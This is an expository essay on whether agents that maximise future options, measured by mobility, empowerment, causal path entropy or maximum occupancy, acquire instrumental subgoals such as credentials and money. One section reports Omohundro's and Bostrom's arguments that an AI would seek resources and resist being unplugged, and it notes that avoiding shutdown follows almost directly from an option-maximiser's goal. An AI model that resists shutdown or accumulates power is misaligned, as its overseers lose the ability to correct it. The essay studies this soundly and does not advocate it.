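# Do agents that maximise future options acquire instrumental subgoals?

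## The question, and what counts as an instrumental subgoal

Several theories of behaviour describe an agent whose only aim is to keep as many futures as possible within reach. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) proposes an aim of this kind to guide organisms and robots when more specific drives are missing. *Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013) proposes another in the language of physics, and simulates small mechanical systems that follow it. Any such agent is an *option-maximiser*. Its final goal (what it values for its own sake) is to have as many options as possible, by some stated count, where an option is a future the agent could bring about from its current state.

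The question is whether an agent that wants only to keep its options open would, for example, spend four years on a degree. Studying reduces the student's options at first, by leaving less money, less free time and less freedom to move to another city, but the degree later opens up new jobs. A person who wants to become a vet has a reason to accept this. An agent with no particular career in mind might have a reason too, or it might lose more options during the four years than the later jobs add. A degree is a credential, which is something that takes time or effort to get and is mainly useful for unlocking later options. Licences and passwords are also credentials. The same question arises for resources, which are stocks such as money or energy that an agent spends to make actions possible.

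The answer depends on how the agent counts futures, and on what makes the degree a subgoal rather than something the agent happens to acquire along the way.

### A robot, a keycard and a lift

Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from numerical rewards, supplies most of the vocabulary. In the standard model, which Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, set out, the agent is in some state $s$ at each step and picks an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s'|s,a)$ and returns a reward. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the action to take or the probability of taking each action. An ordinary agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

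$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-t} R_{i+1},$$

where $R$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that weights each further step down. For an option-maximiser, a count of options takes the place of the reward. (Confusingly, the same literature uses "option" for a learned routine such as opening a door. "Skill" is a better word for that.)

In this example, a robot is in the lobby of an office building. Three offices open off the lobby, and each has a back room. A cupboard off the lobby holds a keycard, which the robot picks up on entering. The lift can take the robot from the lobby to any of twenty floors in one step, but it opens only if the robot has the card. There is also a rubbish chute, and a robot that drops into it stays at the bottom permanently. At each step the robot can stay put or move to an adjoining place. Its state consists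 of its location and whether it has the card.

An absorbing state is one that the agent cannot leave. Death and permanent shutdown are the usual examples. Tarsney (2025) observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that a destroyed agent has only one strategy left, which is to do nothing.

Suppose the robot counts the different places it could reach within its horizon (the number of steps it looks ahead) and moves to wherever that count is highest. This measure is cruder than any that researchers have proposed, but it is enough to show how maximising options works.

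| Where the robot stands | Places within 1 step | Places within 2 steps | Within 2 steps, lift broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby, no card | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Cupboard, with card | 2 | 26 | 6 |
| Lobby, with card | 26 | 29 | 9 |
| Bottom of the chute | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A robot that plans one step ahead never fetches the card, because the cupboard is a dead end within that horizon, but one that plans two steps ahead goes straight to the cupboard.

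With a horizon of three, the robot has time to go to the cupboard, return and ride the lift, so the count is 29 both in the lobby without the card and in the cupboard. The robot therefore has no reason to fetch the card now instead of later, or ever. Discounting breaks the tie. If a place $k$ steps away counts for $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and no cut-off, the lobby without the card scores about 22.5, the cupboard 23.5, and the lobby with the card 25.9, so the robot fetches the card.

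### Options as means and options as the goal

This claim is easily confused with a better-known one. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His usual example is a robot that cares only about winning chess games. It needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it could use money for chess books and tutors. It will therefore develop "instrumental subgoals" to get both, as Omohundro put it in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). It will also resist being unplugged, because it can't win games while it is off. The general reason, given in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is that more space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal.

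Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) stated the idea more carefully as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list covers self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, improving cognition, improving technology and acquiring resources. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He noted that people do not have a drive to file their tax returns, although filing them is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies.

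In all of this, options are a means to some further goal. Tarsney lists keeping one's options open among the proposed convergent instrumental goals, alongside resources and information. The chess robot pursues money because money lets it do more things, some of which win chess games. For an option-maximiser, having options is the final goal, and the open question is what serves as a means to it.

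Both claims rely on the link from money to options, so evidence about that link bears on both. They differ in how the agent values options and when it should spend the money. The chess robot gains nothing from an option that could never matter to chess, and it should spend the money when it finds the right tutor. The option-maximiser gives full value even to options it will never use, so it should spend only if the purchase opens more options than the payment closes. Even if options are useful for nearly every goal, it doesn't follow that an agent with options as its goal would study, save or earn. Whether it would depends on how options are counted and on the environment.

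Survival illustrates the difference. Bostrom argues that agents that place no final value on their own survival would still often care about it as a means. For an option-maximiser, death leaves one future, or close to it, so avoiding death follows almost directly from the definition of its goal and is barely a means at all.

### Three tests

An instrumental subgoal is something an agent pursues because it helps achieve a further goal. This definition can be read as a weak claim or a strong one, and it helps to test for each separately.

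A thing passes the *value test* if having it raises the final objective through what it later allows. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin gives the example of a person who has an instrumental reason to put up an umbrella only if doing so promotes one of their goals. They have no such reason if the umbrella is full of holes or if they want to get wet. Philosophers disagree about what it means to "promote" a goal, and Sharadin argues that the leading accounts do not support the alarming versions of instrumental convergence. An option-maximiser with a stated count avoids much of that dispute, because a thing promotes its goal if the count goes up. The keycard passes the value test at a horizon of two but not at a horizon of one.

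The value test is easy to pass. A working lift passes it, though the robot in the example does nothing to keep the lift working. The test can even be trivial. Tarsney quotes a complaint by the philosopher Gallow that on some definitions of power it is "tautological that power would be instrumentally valuable to have". Likewise, if "resource" just means whatever increases the count, every resource passes the test by definition.

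The *detour test* is about behaviour. A thing passes if the agent gives up options now to get it, and stops trying once the link to later options is cut. The keycard passes. The robot can reach six places in one step from the lobby and only two from the cupboard, but it goes to the cupboard anyway to gain access to the twenty floors. If the lift is broken and the robot knows it, the robot stays in the lobby, because it can then reach nine places from there and only six from the cupboard, as the last column of the table shows.

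Both halves are necessary because without the sacrifice, the agent might be collecting something along a route it would have taken anyway, and without the second half, it might value keycards for their own sake. We can expect the second half to distinguish subgoals from final goals because, as Bostrom argues, an agent has reason to protect its final goals from change but will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns more. For the degree, the test would be to abolish the rule that certain jobs require one and see whether the agent drops out.

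The test is hard to run in practice. A degree brings friends, a library card and a visa as well as a certificate, and the observer has to cut all of those links. An agent that learned by trial and error may also keep going to the cupboard for the card for a while after the lift breaks, so the observer has to wait to find out whether it is learning slowly or values the card for its own sake.

An agent passes the *representation test* if it holds the subgoal internally as something to be reached. Some artificial agents clearly pass. Klissarov and colleagues describe designs in which each skill has its own reward function, separate from the environment's reward, which some researchers call a "subgoal reward". Şimşek and Barto built such an agent in *Using Relative Novelty to Identify Useful Temporal Abstractions in Reinforcement Learning* (2004). When their algorithm chooses a subgoal, it trains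 a skill with a large positive reward for reaching it, a small penalty for each step on the way, and a large penalty for leaving the area where the skill applies.

The lobby robot passes the detour test, but it fails the representation test because it only compares 9 with 26 and moves, and no part of it stands for "get the card". Whether that matters depends on what the term "instrumental subgoal" is used for. Tarsney's formal treatment represents an agent's instrumental goals by its dispositions to choose between future decision situations, which requires no inner representation. That seems to be enough to predict whether an option-maximiser will study or save. A stored subgoal matters more for the question of what happens when its original purpose disappears, because the subgoal could remain in the agent.

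A subgoal in the strongest sense passes all of these tests. An agent can hold a subgoal internally that fails the value test, and Şimşek and Barto treat this as a real danger. They weight a false alarm a hundred times as heavily as a miss, because arbitrary subgoals do considerable harm until the agent learns that they are worthless.

### Landmarks and bottlenecks

Research on automated planning has a precise notion that helps identify candidate instrumental subgoals, called a landmark. A planning problem consists of a starting state, a set of possible actions and a goal condition, and a plan is a sequence of actions. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) uses Richter and Westphal's definition, in which a condition is a landmark if it is true at some time in every plan that achieves the goal. If the goal is to be on the seventh floor, then "has the keycard" is a landmark. The two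 conditions also have a necessary ordering, because in every plan the robot must have the card at the step immediately before it arrives.

Landmarks are facts about the problem, and some are uninteresting. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (2011) notes that the starting facts and the goal itself are trivially landmarks, and that in a task with no solution every fact is one. The bigger difficulty is that the definition needs a goal condition, and an option-maximiser isn't trying to reach any particular state.

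One remedy is to replace the goal with a region. In reinforcement learning, a bottleneck is a state that every route into some region must pass through, like the only door to a room. *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals* (McGovern and Barto, 2001) looks for similar states by finding what several paths to a solution have in common, but this still assumes a task to solve. *Grounding subgoals in information transitions* (Van Dijk and Polani, 2011) keeps the map fixed, allows many possible goals on it, and measures how much an agent needs to remember about its current goal at each state to choose its next action. An agent heading for a door that all the goals lie behind doesn't need to remember which goal it is pursuing.

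Şimşek and Barto's version suits an option-maximiser best because it uses no reward function. Their "access states" lead to a part of the world that is otherwise unavailable or hard to reach. Their examples include doorways, lifts, airports and building a tool that makes new activities possible. They point out that getting to the doorway is useful regardless of what the agent has to do in the other room.

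Şimşek and Barto's method assumes that a doorway tends to separate familiar ground from unfamiliar ground. The novelty of a state is $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of recent visits. Each time the agent passes through a state, the algorithm divides the novelty of the next few states by the novelty of the few before it. States where this ratio is often high become subgoals. In a grid of two rooms joined by one doorway, the algorithm chose the doorway in 25 of 30 runs, and 96% of all the subgoals it chose were within two steps of it. Şimşek and Barto acknowledge that they tuned the method on this grid. The method was less accurate on a grid of six rooms, which is a fairer test. There, 30% of the chosen subgoals were doorways and another 24% were one step away. The agent still learned its task much faster with these subgoals.

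A bottleneck is a promising candidate for the value test, but it may not pass. The hatch of the rubbish chute is a bottleneck, yet the region behind it contains only one state. An agent also won't necessarily go out of its way to reach a door just because it exists. The notion of a bottleneck fits credentials better than resources, because an agent either has a licence or does not, while money comes in amounts and no particular coin is needed for every route. We can treat money as a bottleneck by setting a threshold, such as having at least the deposit for a flat, but much of money's usefulness comes from counting towards many thresholds at once.

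### Is money a means to options, or is it options?

A means can cause its end, or it can be part of what the end consists in, which is a constitutive relation. Studying causes later options, such as job offers. Having money may instead be a way of having options, just as holding four aces is a way of having a strong hand.

Klyubin and colleagues come close to the constitutive reading. They write that the nutrients around a bacterium, the social status of a chimpanzee and the money in a person's bank account all "quantify the options available" to the organism. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that their measure of the variety of future paths could yield a new physical definition of wealth. If wealth is the same thing as reachable futures, then an option-maximiser that wants wealth has not acquired a subgoal, because it wanted that from the start. The value test becomes trivial, and the detour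 test cannot be applied because there is no link between the two to cut.

The same passage by Klyubin and colleagues also contains a causal explanation, however. More sugar means that the bacterium survives longer, and *hence* has more chances to move somewhere better. The formal setting supports this version. An agent's options depend on its present state and on the transition probabilities, and one can change the probabilities while holding the state fixed. A bank balance is part of the state. If the agent is moved to an uninhabited island with its balance untouched, it loses almost everything the money made possible. So the balance is a causal means, and an observer can check whether the agent goes on saving once there is nothing to buy. *Purchasing power*, by contrast, consists of what the agent could buy, so it cannot survive the move.

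Calling money a subgoal therefore makes sense if "money" means the balance, but much less sense if it means the power to buy things. Earning is a causal means in either case, because an agent that gives up a month of free movement for wages has taken a detour. The same distinction applies to credentials. A medical licence partly consists in permission to practise, while the years of training are a causal means of getting the licence.

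### Reading goals into behaviour

A sceptic can object that observers read subgoals into an agent's behaviour. Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated a disk that moves to keep its possible future paths varied. The disk knocks a smaller disk into a tube, which frees another disk stuck inside. They describe this as tool use. Anyone could run such a simulation, see where the disks end up, and then name them "hand", "tool" and "food" to make the result look clever.

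This complaint is only partly fair to the paper. Wissner-Gross and Freer present the roles as part of the design. They modelled the puzzle on experiments with chimpanzees and crows, making the first disk too large for the tube and the second small enough to fit. The looser analogies came in the publicity. The science writer Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, had defended the work against criticism by Gary Marcus and Ernie Davis, and found the paper itself "quite soberly presented". He came to understand their scepticism after watching a promotional video for Wissner-Gross's company, Entropica, which set the disks beside real animals and claimed that the software could earn money trading stocks without being told to. Ball wondered whether it had made actual money or had only done reasonably well in a simple market simulation.

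Choosing labels in advance does not settle the matter, though. Calling the small disk a "tool" implies that the large disk struck it *in order to* free the third, and the movement alone does not establish that. The value test does not help, because an observer can work out after the fact that almost any outcome opened some path. The representation test gives a clear negative answer, but that answer does not address the objection. The force on the disk is an average over short-term pushes, each weighted by the variety of long-term paths it leads to, and no term in it represents a tool.

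The detour test does answer the sceptic. We can fix the third disk in place so that nothing can free it, recompute the force, and see whether the large disk still moves toward the small one. If it does, "tool" was only the observer's interpretation of a collision. If it doesn't, the movement depended partly on the prospect of freeing the third disk, and "tool" describes a real dependence. The claim about trading stocks would need the same test, to see whether the software keeps trading when its profits can't buy anything.

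## How reachable futures are counted

Counting places works for the lobby robot because its building is small and nothing in it happens by chance. In other environments, an action can fail, several actions can have the same effect, and many routes can lead to one destination. The published measures handle these complications differently enough to change what an agent does.

### Mobility

The simplest count is mobility, the number of moves available in the present situation:

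$$M(s) = |\mathcal{A}(s)|,$$

where $\mathcal{A}(s)$ is the set of actions the agent can take in state $s$. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), took the idea from the board game Othello, where the discovery of mobility was a breakthrough in strategy. Other things being equal, a player with eight legal moves is better off than a player with three. The lobby robot has a mobility of 6 without the keycard and 26 with it.

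Klyubin and colleagues point out that different actions can have the same result, and that one action can have different results at different times. If a bad repair made all twenty lift buttons lead to the basement, the robot with the card would still have 26 moves, but they would lead to only seven places. Othello players can ignore this problem because every legal move produces a different board. Mobility also counts options only one move ahead.

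### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over what it will later sense, rather than the number of moves it has. Klyubin and colleagues treat the environment as a communication channel, with the agent's actions as the input and its sensor readings as the output. An agent with a hundred actions that all produce the same reading can send no information through this channel.

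Let $A^n_t$ be a sequence of $n$ actions starting at time $t$, and $S_{t+n}$ the sensor reading $n$ steps later. The environment determines the probability of each reading after each sequence. The mutual information between the two is

$$I(A^n_t; S_{t+n}) = H(S_{t+n}) - H(S_{t+n} \mid A^n_t).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, $-\sum p \log_2 p$, which measures in bits how uncertain an outcome is. The term after the minus sign is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows which actions the agent took. Empowerment is the largest value this difference can reach over all the ways of choosing action sequences:

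$$\mathcal{E}_n = \max_{p(a^n_t)} I(A^n_t; S_{t+n}).$$

In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) interprets the subtraction as the variety of outcomes minus the part of that variety the agent does not control.

Some one-step cases show how this works:

- Four actions lead reliably to four different states. If the agent chooses evenly, the reading has 2 bits of entropy, and knowing the action removes all of it. Empowerment is 2 bits.
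- Four actions each land at random on the same four states. The reading is just as varied, but knowing the action doesn't help to predict it. Empowerment is $2 - 2 = 0$ bits.
- A switch has two settings, and 10% of the time it produces the effect of the wrong one. The variety is 1 bit, and the remaining uncertainty is $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$ bits. Empowerment is about 0.53 bits, equivalent to roughly 1.4 reliable options instead of two.

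In a deterministic world that the agent observes fully, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states reachable at step $n$. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv calculate this in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) for an infinite grid where the agent can stay put or move to one of four adjacent cells. The agent can reach $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ cells in $n$ steps, so its empowerment is 2.3 bits for one step (5 cells) and 5.9 bits for five steps (61 cells).

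If the lobby robot's sensor reports only its location, its two-step empowerment is $\log_2 9 \approx 3.2$ bits in the lobby without the card, $\log_2 26 \approx 4.7$ bits in the cupboard, and zero at the bottom of the chute. If the sensor also registers the card, the lobby figure rises to $\log_2 10$, because going to the cupboard and back then gives a different final reading from standing still.

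The maximum in the formula is taken over everything the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. In their 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" of its body. Empowerment is therefore a property of a situation, and a designer has to add a rule for choosing actions based on it. The usual rule is to move to the neighbouring state with the highest empowerment.

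The standard version is also open-loop: the agent fixes the whole action sequence in advance and cannot react to what it senses on the way. This can understate the control of an agent that corrects its mistakes, such as a robot that sees a switch misfire and flicks it again. Klyubin and colleagues note that a version with feedback is possible but harder to compute.

To guide behaviour, an agent also has to calculate empowerment separately for each situation. Chen and Prokopenko (2025), in *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, distinguish this context-dependent version from a general one that averages over situations before calculating empowerment. For example, if the same pair of buttons has opposite effects in two rooms, the agent has 1 bit of control in either room. But if it is equally likely to be in either room, and the calculation ignores which one it is in, each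 button seems to work at random and general empowerment is zero.

### Causal path entropy

Wissner-Gross and Freer count whole histories instead of end points. They start from entropic forces, which push a physical system towards states that have more possible microscopic arrangements. A stretched polymer chain pulls back, for example, because a slack chain can fold in many more ways than a taut one. The entropic force is the temperature multiplied by the gradient of the entropy. Wissner-Gross and Freer keep this form but calculate the entropy over the system's possible future paths instead of its present arrangements.

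The causal path entropy of a present state $x(0)$ is

$$S_c(x(0), \tau) = -k_B \int \Pr\big(x(t) \mid x(0)\big)\, \ln \Pr\big(x(t) \mid x(0)\big)\, \mathcal{D}x(t).$$

The integral runs over every path $x(t)$ the system could follow for a time $\tau$, and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which sets the units. Many equally likely paths give a high value, and a single certain path gives zero. The force is

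$$F = T_c\, \nabla S_c,$$

so it points in the direction in which the entropy of future paths rises fastest.

For example, suppose a particle in a corridor of five cells hops left or right with equal probability at each tick, except at the ends, where it can only hop inwards. Over two ticks, a particle starting in the middle cell has four equally likely paths, so the entropy is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ in units of $k_B$. From an end cell there are two equally likely paths, and the entropy is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. From each of the other two cells, one path has probability 1/2 and two have probability 1/4, so the entropy is about 1.04. The entropy rises towards the middle of the corridor, so the force pushes the particle that way.

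The force has two free parameters, the time horizon $\tau$ and the "causal path temperature" $T_c$, which sets how strongly the force acts compared with everything else that moves the system. Wissner-Gross and Freer found interesting behaviour in all four of their simulated systems when both parameters were large enough. For a cart balancing a pole, $k_B T_c$ had to exceed the energy needed to lift the hanging pole, and $\tau$ had to exceed the time the pole takes to swing through a half-circle.

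The force vanishes in three cases. If the corridor is endless, so that the rules are the same everywhere, every cell has four equally likely paths and the entropy has no slope. If $\tau$ shrinks to zero, paths have no time to diverge. If the system and its surroundings are deterministic, each cell has exactly one path, so the entropy is zero everywhere.

Causal path entropy differs sharply from empowerment in a deterministic world. In the simulations, random thermal kicks generate the paths that go into the entropy, and the agent does not steer along them. A position therefore scores well if drifting from it would produce varied histories. Without randomness, a causal entropic agent has no force acting on it, even though reliable actions raise empowerment. The lobby robot would have causal path entropy only if we imagined it wandering the building at random.

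A slope also requires continuous space, so choices between discrete options, such as doors, need another rule. Mann and Garnett (2014), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, assign equal probability to every available future path. If one door leads to four paths and the other to one, the agent takes the four-path door with probability 4/5. They derive this rule from an observer's ignorance of what the agent will do, without assuming that the agent is trying to maximise anything. The same mathematics can therefore describe a forecaster's uncertainty or an agent's goal, but the agent is an option-maximiser only if it describes the agent's goal.

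### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents aim to produce as much variety as they can in their own future actions and states. The value of being in state $s$ under policy $\pi$ is

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Big(\alpha H(A \mid s_t) + \beta H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\Big) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

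At each step the agent receives a reward equal to the entropy of its own choice, weighted by $\alpha > 0$, plus the entropy of the outcome given that choice, weighted by $\beta \geq 0$. It discounts future rewards by $\gamma$, as before. An absorbing state offers one action and one outcome forever, so its value is zero. Entropies use natural logarithms, so 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.

Because the total is a sum over steps, the best value obeys a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through this step's gain and the value of the states that follow. It has the solution

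$$V^*(s) = \alpha \ln \sum_a \exp\left(\frac{\beta H(S' \mid s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) V^*(s')}{\alpha}\right).$$

This "log-sum-exponential" is a soft version of taking the maximum. If $\alpha = 1$ and one action is available with a score of 5, the state is worth 5. With two such actions it is worth $5 + \ln 2$, so having a second good action adds value. The best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to its exponential term in that sum, a rule known as a softmax:

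$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\big[\beta H(S' \mid s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) V^*(s')\big]/\alpha\right)}{\sum_{b} \exp\left(\big[\beta H(S' \mid s,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,b) V^*(s')\big]/\alpha\right)}.$$

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that there is only one solution, that no policy does better, and that an iterative calculation reaches it from any starting guess.

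Suppose one of Mann and Garnett's two doors leads to a room with four exits, the other leads to a room with one, and every exit leads to an absorbing state. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the rooms have values $\ln 4$ and 0, and the agent takes the four-exit door with probability $4^{0.9}/(4^{0.9}+1) \approx 0.78$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, this probability approaches 4/5 and all five paths become equally likely. The policy has a value of 1.50, compared with 1.25 for always taking the better door and 1.32 for choosing by coin toss. The agent sometimes takes the worse door because varying its choice adds to the variety it maximises.

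We can also solve the equations for the office building if we assume that on each floor the robot can only stay or ride back down. With the same $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, the lobby is worth 15.8 without the card and 18.6 with it, and the cupboard is worth 17.0. From the lobby without the card, the robot goes to the cupboard with probability 0.58, stays where it is with probability 0.21, enters each office with probability 0.07, and drops down the chute about once in seven million choices.

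Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also argue that entropy is the only reasonable measure of occupancy. They start with the gain $C(p)$ from making a transition of probability $p$, and impose these conditions:

- The gain depends only on $p$.
- It falls as $p$ rises, so rarer transitions bring more.
- Its derivative is continuous.
- The expected gain from a two-step path equals the expected gain from its first step plus the expected gain from its second.

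The form of $C$ follows mainly from the additivity condition. A transition with probability 1 must bring no gain, because two such transitions in a row would otherwise be worth both $C(1)$ and $2C(1)$. Applying the condition to a specially built chain of states gives $C(t/n) = C(t) + C(1/n)$ for any probability $t$ and whole number $n$. With the other conditions, this leaves only $C(p) = -k \ln p$ for some positive $k$, and the average of this gain is entropy. A plausible alternative such as $C(p) = 1 - p$ violates additivity, because two fair coin flips would bring $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$ as a single path but $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$ when taken separately.

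The proof is convincing to anyone who accepts its conditions, but an option-maximiser doesn't have to use an additive measure, and empowerment isn't additive. The theorem also leaves open how to weight the entropy of actions ($\alpha$) against the entropy of outcomes ($\beta$). It concerns the joint probability of an action and its outcome, which corresponds to $\alpha = \beta$, but Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues let the weights differ and use $\beta = 0$ by default in their simulations. The choice of $\beta$ makes no difference in a deterministic world, where outcomes have no entropy, but in a noisy one it changes what the agent maximises.

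### A family of different agents

"Maximising future options" names a family of different agents. The table shows the standard form of each.

| Measure | What it counts | How far ahead | Unpredictable outcomes | How the agent moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Available moves | One move | Make no difference | To the position with most moves |
| Empowerment | End states it can control | Fixed number of steps | Lower the score | Greedily, to the best neighbouring state |
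| Causal path entropy | Whole paths | Fixed time | Raise the score | Up the local slope |
| Maximum occupancy | Whole paths of actions and states | No cut-off, with discounting | Raise the score if $\beta > 0$ | By planning, with random choices |

Counting paths gives much larger totals than counting end states. On the endless grid, five steps allow $5^5 = 3{,}125$ sequences of moves but lead to only 61 cells. A maximum occupancy agent treats two routes to the same office as two futures, so it can gain by wandering in circles, while an empowerment agent gains nothing from the second route. This difference is partly a convention, because Klyubin and colleagues allow a designer to replace the final sensor reading with the whole sequence of readings.

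How chance is treated affects the scores even over a single step. The next table gives one-step scores for an agent that is equally likely to choose each of its actions. All scores except mobility are in bits, and path entropy is calculated here only over the states the agent passes through.

| Situation | Mobility | Empowerment | Path entropy | Occupancy, $\beta = 0$ | Occupancy, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
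| Four actions, four reliable outcomes | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Four actions, each random over the same four states | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Two actions that misfire 10% of the time | 2 | 0.53 | 1 | 1 | 1.47 |
| Twenty lift buttons, all leading to the basement | 20 | 0 | 0 | 4.32 | 4.32 |

Only empowerment falls when the four actions stop working reliably. An occupancy agent with $\beta = 1$ would prefer the broken controls, at least before considering their effect on its later prospects. The lift buttons show that maximum occupancy shares a weakness with mobility, because it counts different actions separately even when they do the same thing.

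Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues suggest that a negative $\beta$ would approximate empowerment by favouring paths with predictable outcomes. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = -1$, the misfiring switch scores $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits, which equals its empowerment. The approximation fails for the twenty lift buttons, which score 4.32 bits although they give the robot no control over where it goes.

An agent with a fixed horizon counts nothing beyond it. Klyubin and colleagues observe that empowerment jumps once the horizon reaches an object the agent can manipulate. The horizon also moves forward with the agent, which is why the lobby robot with a horizon of three could keep putting off the trip to the cupboard. Discounting gradually reduces the weight of more distant futures. An event twenty steps away keeps about 12% of its weight if $\gamma = 0.9$ and 82% if $\gamma = 0.99$.

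Moving greedily is a separate limitation from having a short horizon. One-step empowerment is 2.6 bits in the lobby without the card, 1 bit in the cupboard and 4.7 bits in the lobby with the card. A robot that always moves to the neighbouring state with the highest score stays in the lobby, because it would have to pass through the lower-scoring cupboard to get the card. A robot that instead maximised the sum of these one-step scores over time, discounted with $\gamma = 0.9$, would fetch the card, because the total is about 42 for fetching it and 26 for staying.

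That sum differs from empowerment over many steps. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show why with an example in which an agent moves at random to one of two states. In one state it picks between two actions with equal probability, and in the other it always takes a third. The mutual information between actions and states over the whole path is one bit larger than the sum of the step-by-step values, because the agent's second action reveals which state it reached. In a poster, *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle (MOP) Compared*, Moreno-Bote, Ferro and Ramírez-Ruiz conclude that empowerment has no exact Bellman equation, though approximations exist. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019) give one in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, where they combine empowerment with ordinary reward. So an agent can plan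 with something close to empowerment, even if standard empowerment agents don't plan this way.

The measures also differ in whether the agent uses its options. Once the robot has the card, it can reach 29 places within two steps from the lobby, and at most 27 from anywhere else. A robot that greedily maximises two-step empowerment therefore returns to the lobby and stays there, never riding the lift even though it could. The occupancy robot rides it from the lobby about 70% of the time.

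In *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared*, Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz (2023) report the same contrast in two simulated environments, where empowerment agents kept to a small set of states and actions. They present the contrast as an advantage of maximum occupancy. But that principle maximises varied behaviour, so the comparison favours it. Waiting in the lobby may be the right behaviour for an agent meant to preserve options for later.

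Kiefer describes all the theories as maximising entropy under some constraint. For empowerment, the constraint is control. Maximum occupancy seems to have none, but Kiefer argues that its agents appear goal-directed only because the model divides the world into actions and states in a way that builds in a "survival instinct".

A calculation by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues fits this argument. Their agent maximises $H(A \mid s) - \ln|\mathcal{A}(s)|$, which measures how evenly it chooses among its actions, regardless of how many there are. A living agent that chooses evenly among nine actions scores zero, as does a dead one with a single action, so the agent walks at random and does not try to avoid death.

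## When two futures count as different

All of these measures start from a list of states and actions, and the choice of list can matter as much as the formula. Suppose the twenty floors above the lobby are all empty storage space, and the robot's designer records them as a single state, "upstairs". Within two steps of the cupboard, the robot can now reach 7 states instead of 26. It can still reach 9 from the lobby, so it stays there and never fetches the keycard, even though the building hasn't changed. Fetching the card is worthwhile again only if the designer records the floors as at least four separate states.

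### Counting options

Economists ran into the same problem when they tried to measure freedom of choice. They compare *opportunity sets*, the sets of alternatives from which a person can pick one. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for deciding which of two sets offers more freedom:

- **No choice:** any two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
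- **Monotonicity:** two options together offer more freedom than either one alone.
- **Independence:** adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they compare.

"On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice" (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) proves that only one consistent ranking satisfies three conditions, and it ranks sets by their number of options. The conditions are that all single-option sets tie, that two options rank above either one alone (monotonicity), and that adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they compare. For example, {a} and {c} tie, so adding b to both means {a, b} ties with {b, c}. Likewise, {b} and {d} tie, so adding c to both means {b, c} ties with {c, d}. Therefore {a, b} ties with {c, d}. Swapping one option at a time shows that all sets of the same size tie. Monotonicity puts {a, b} above {a}, and adding further options to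 both sides puts every larger set above every smaller one.

In a deterministic, fully observed world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states an agent can reach, so it ranks situations in the same order as the count itself. Like the count, it ignores how good those states are. A robot permanently stuck in one spot in a comfortable office has zero empowerment, as does a robot stuck at the bottom of the rubbish chute.

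Pattanaik and Xu called counting options "naive". *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees, 2004) reports that they saw their theorem as a sort of impossibility result, which meant rejecting at least one axiom. They suspected that the one to reject was independence. A traveller who can only take the train has no choice, and neither does one who can only take a blue car, so the two have equal freedom. If both can also take a red car, independence implies that {train, red car} offers no more freedom than {blue car, red car}. That seems wrong, because the two cars differ only in colour.

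Amartya Sen attacked the no-choice axiom instead. Suppose one person is allowed only to walk home, and another only to hop home on one leg. Sen thought it absurd to say that they have the same effective freedom when both would rather walk. By the same reasoning, a person who can already walk gains nothing from permission to hop, which counts against monotonicity too.

An option-maximiser that counts literally would give up walking in exchange for two ways of hopping, as Sen's objection suggests. Looking further ahead reduces the problem a little, because hopping is slow and tiring and may leave the agent with fewer options later. But the agent still responds only to differences that affect later counts, so it has no reason to avoid a miserable job if a better one leads to the same openings.

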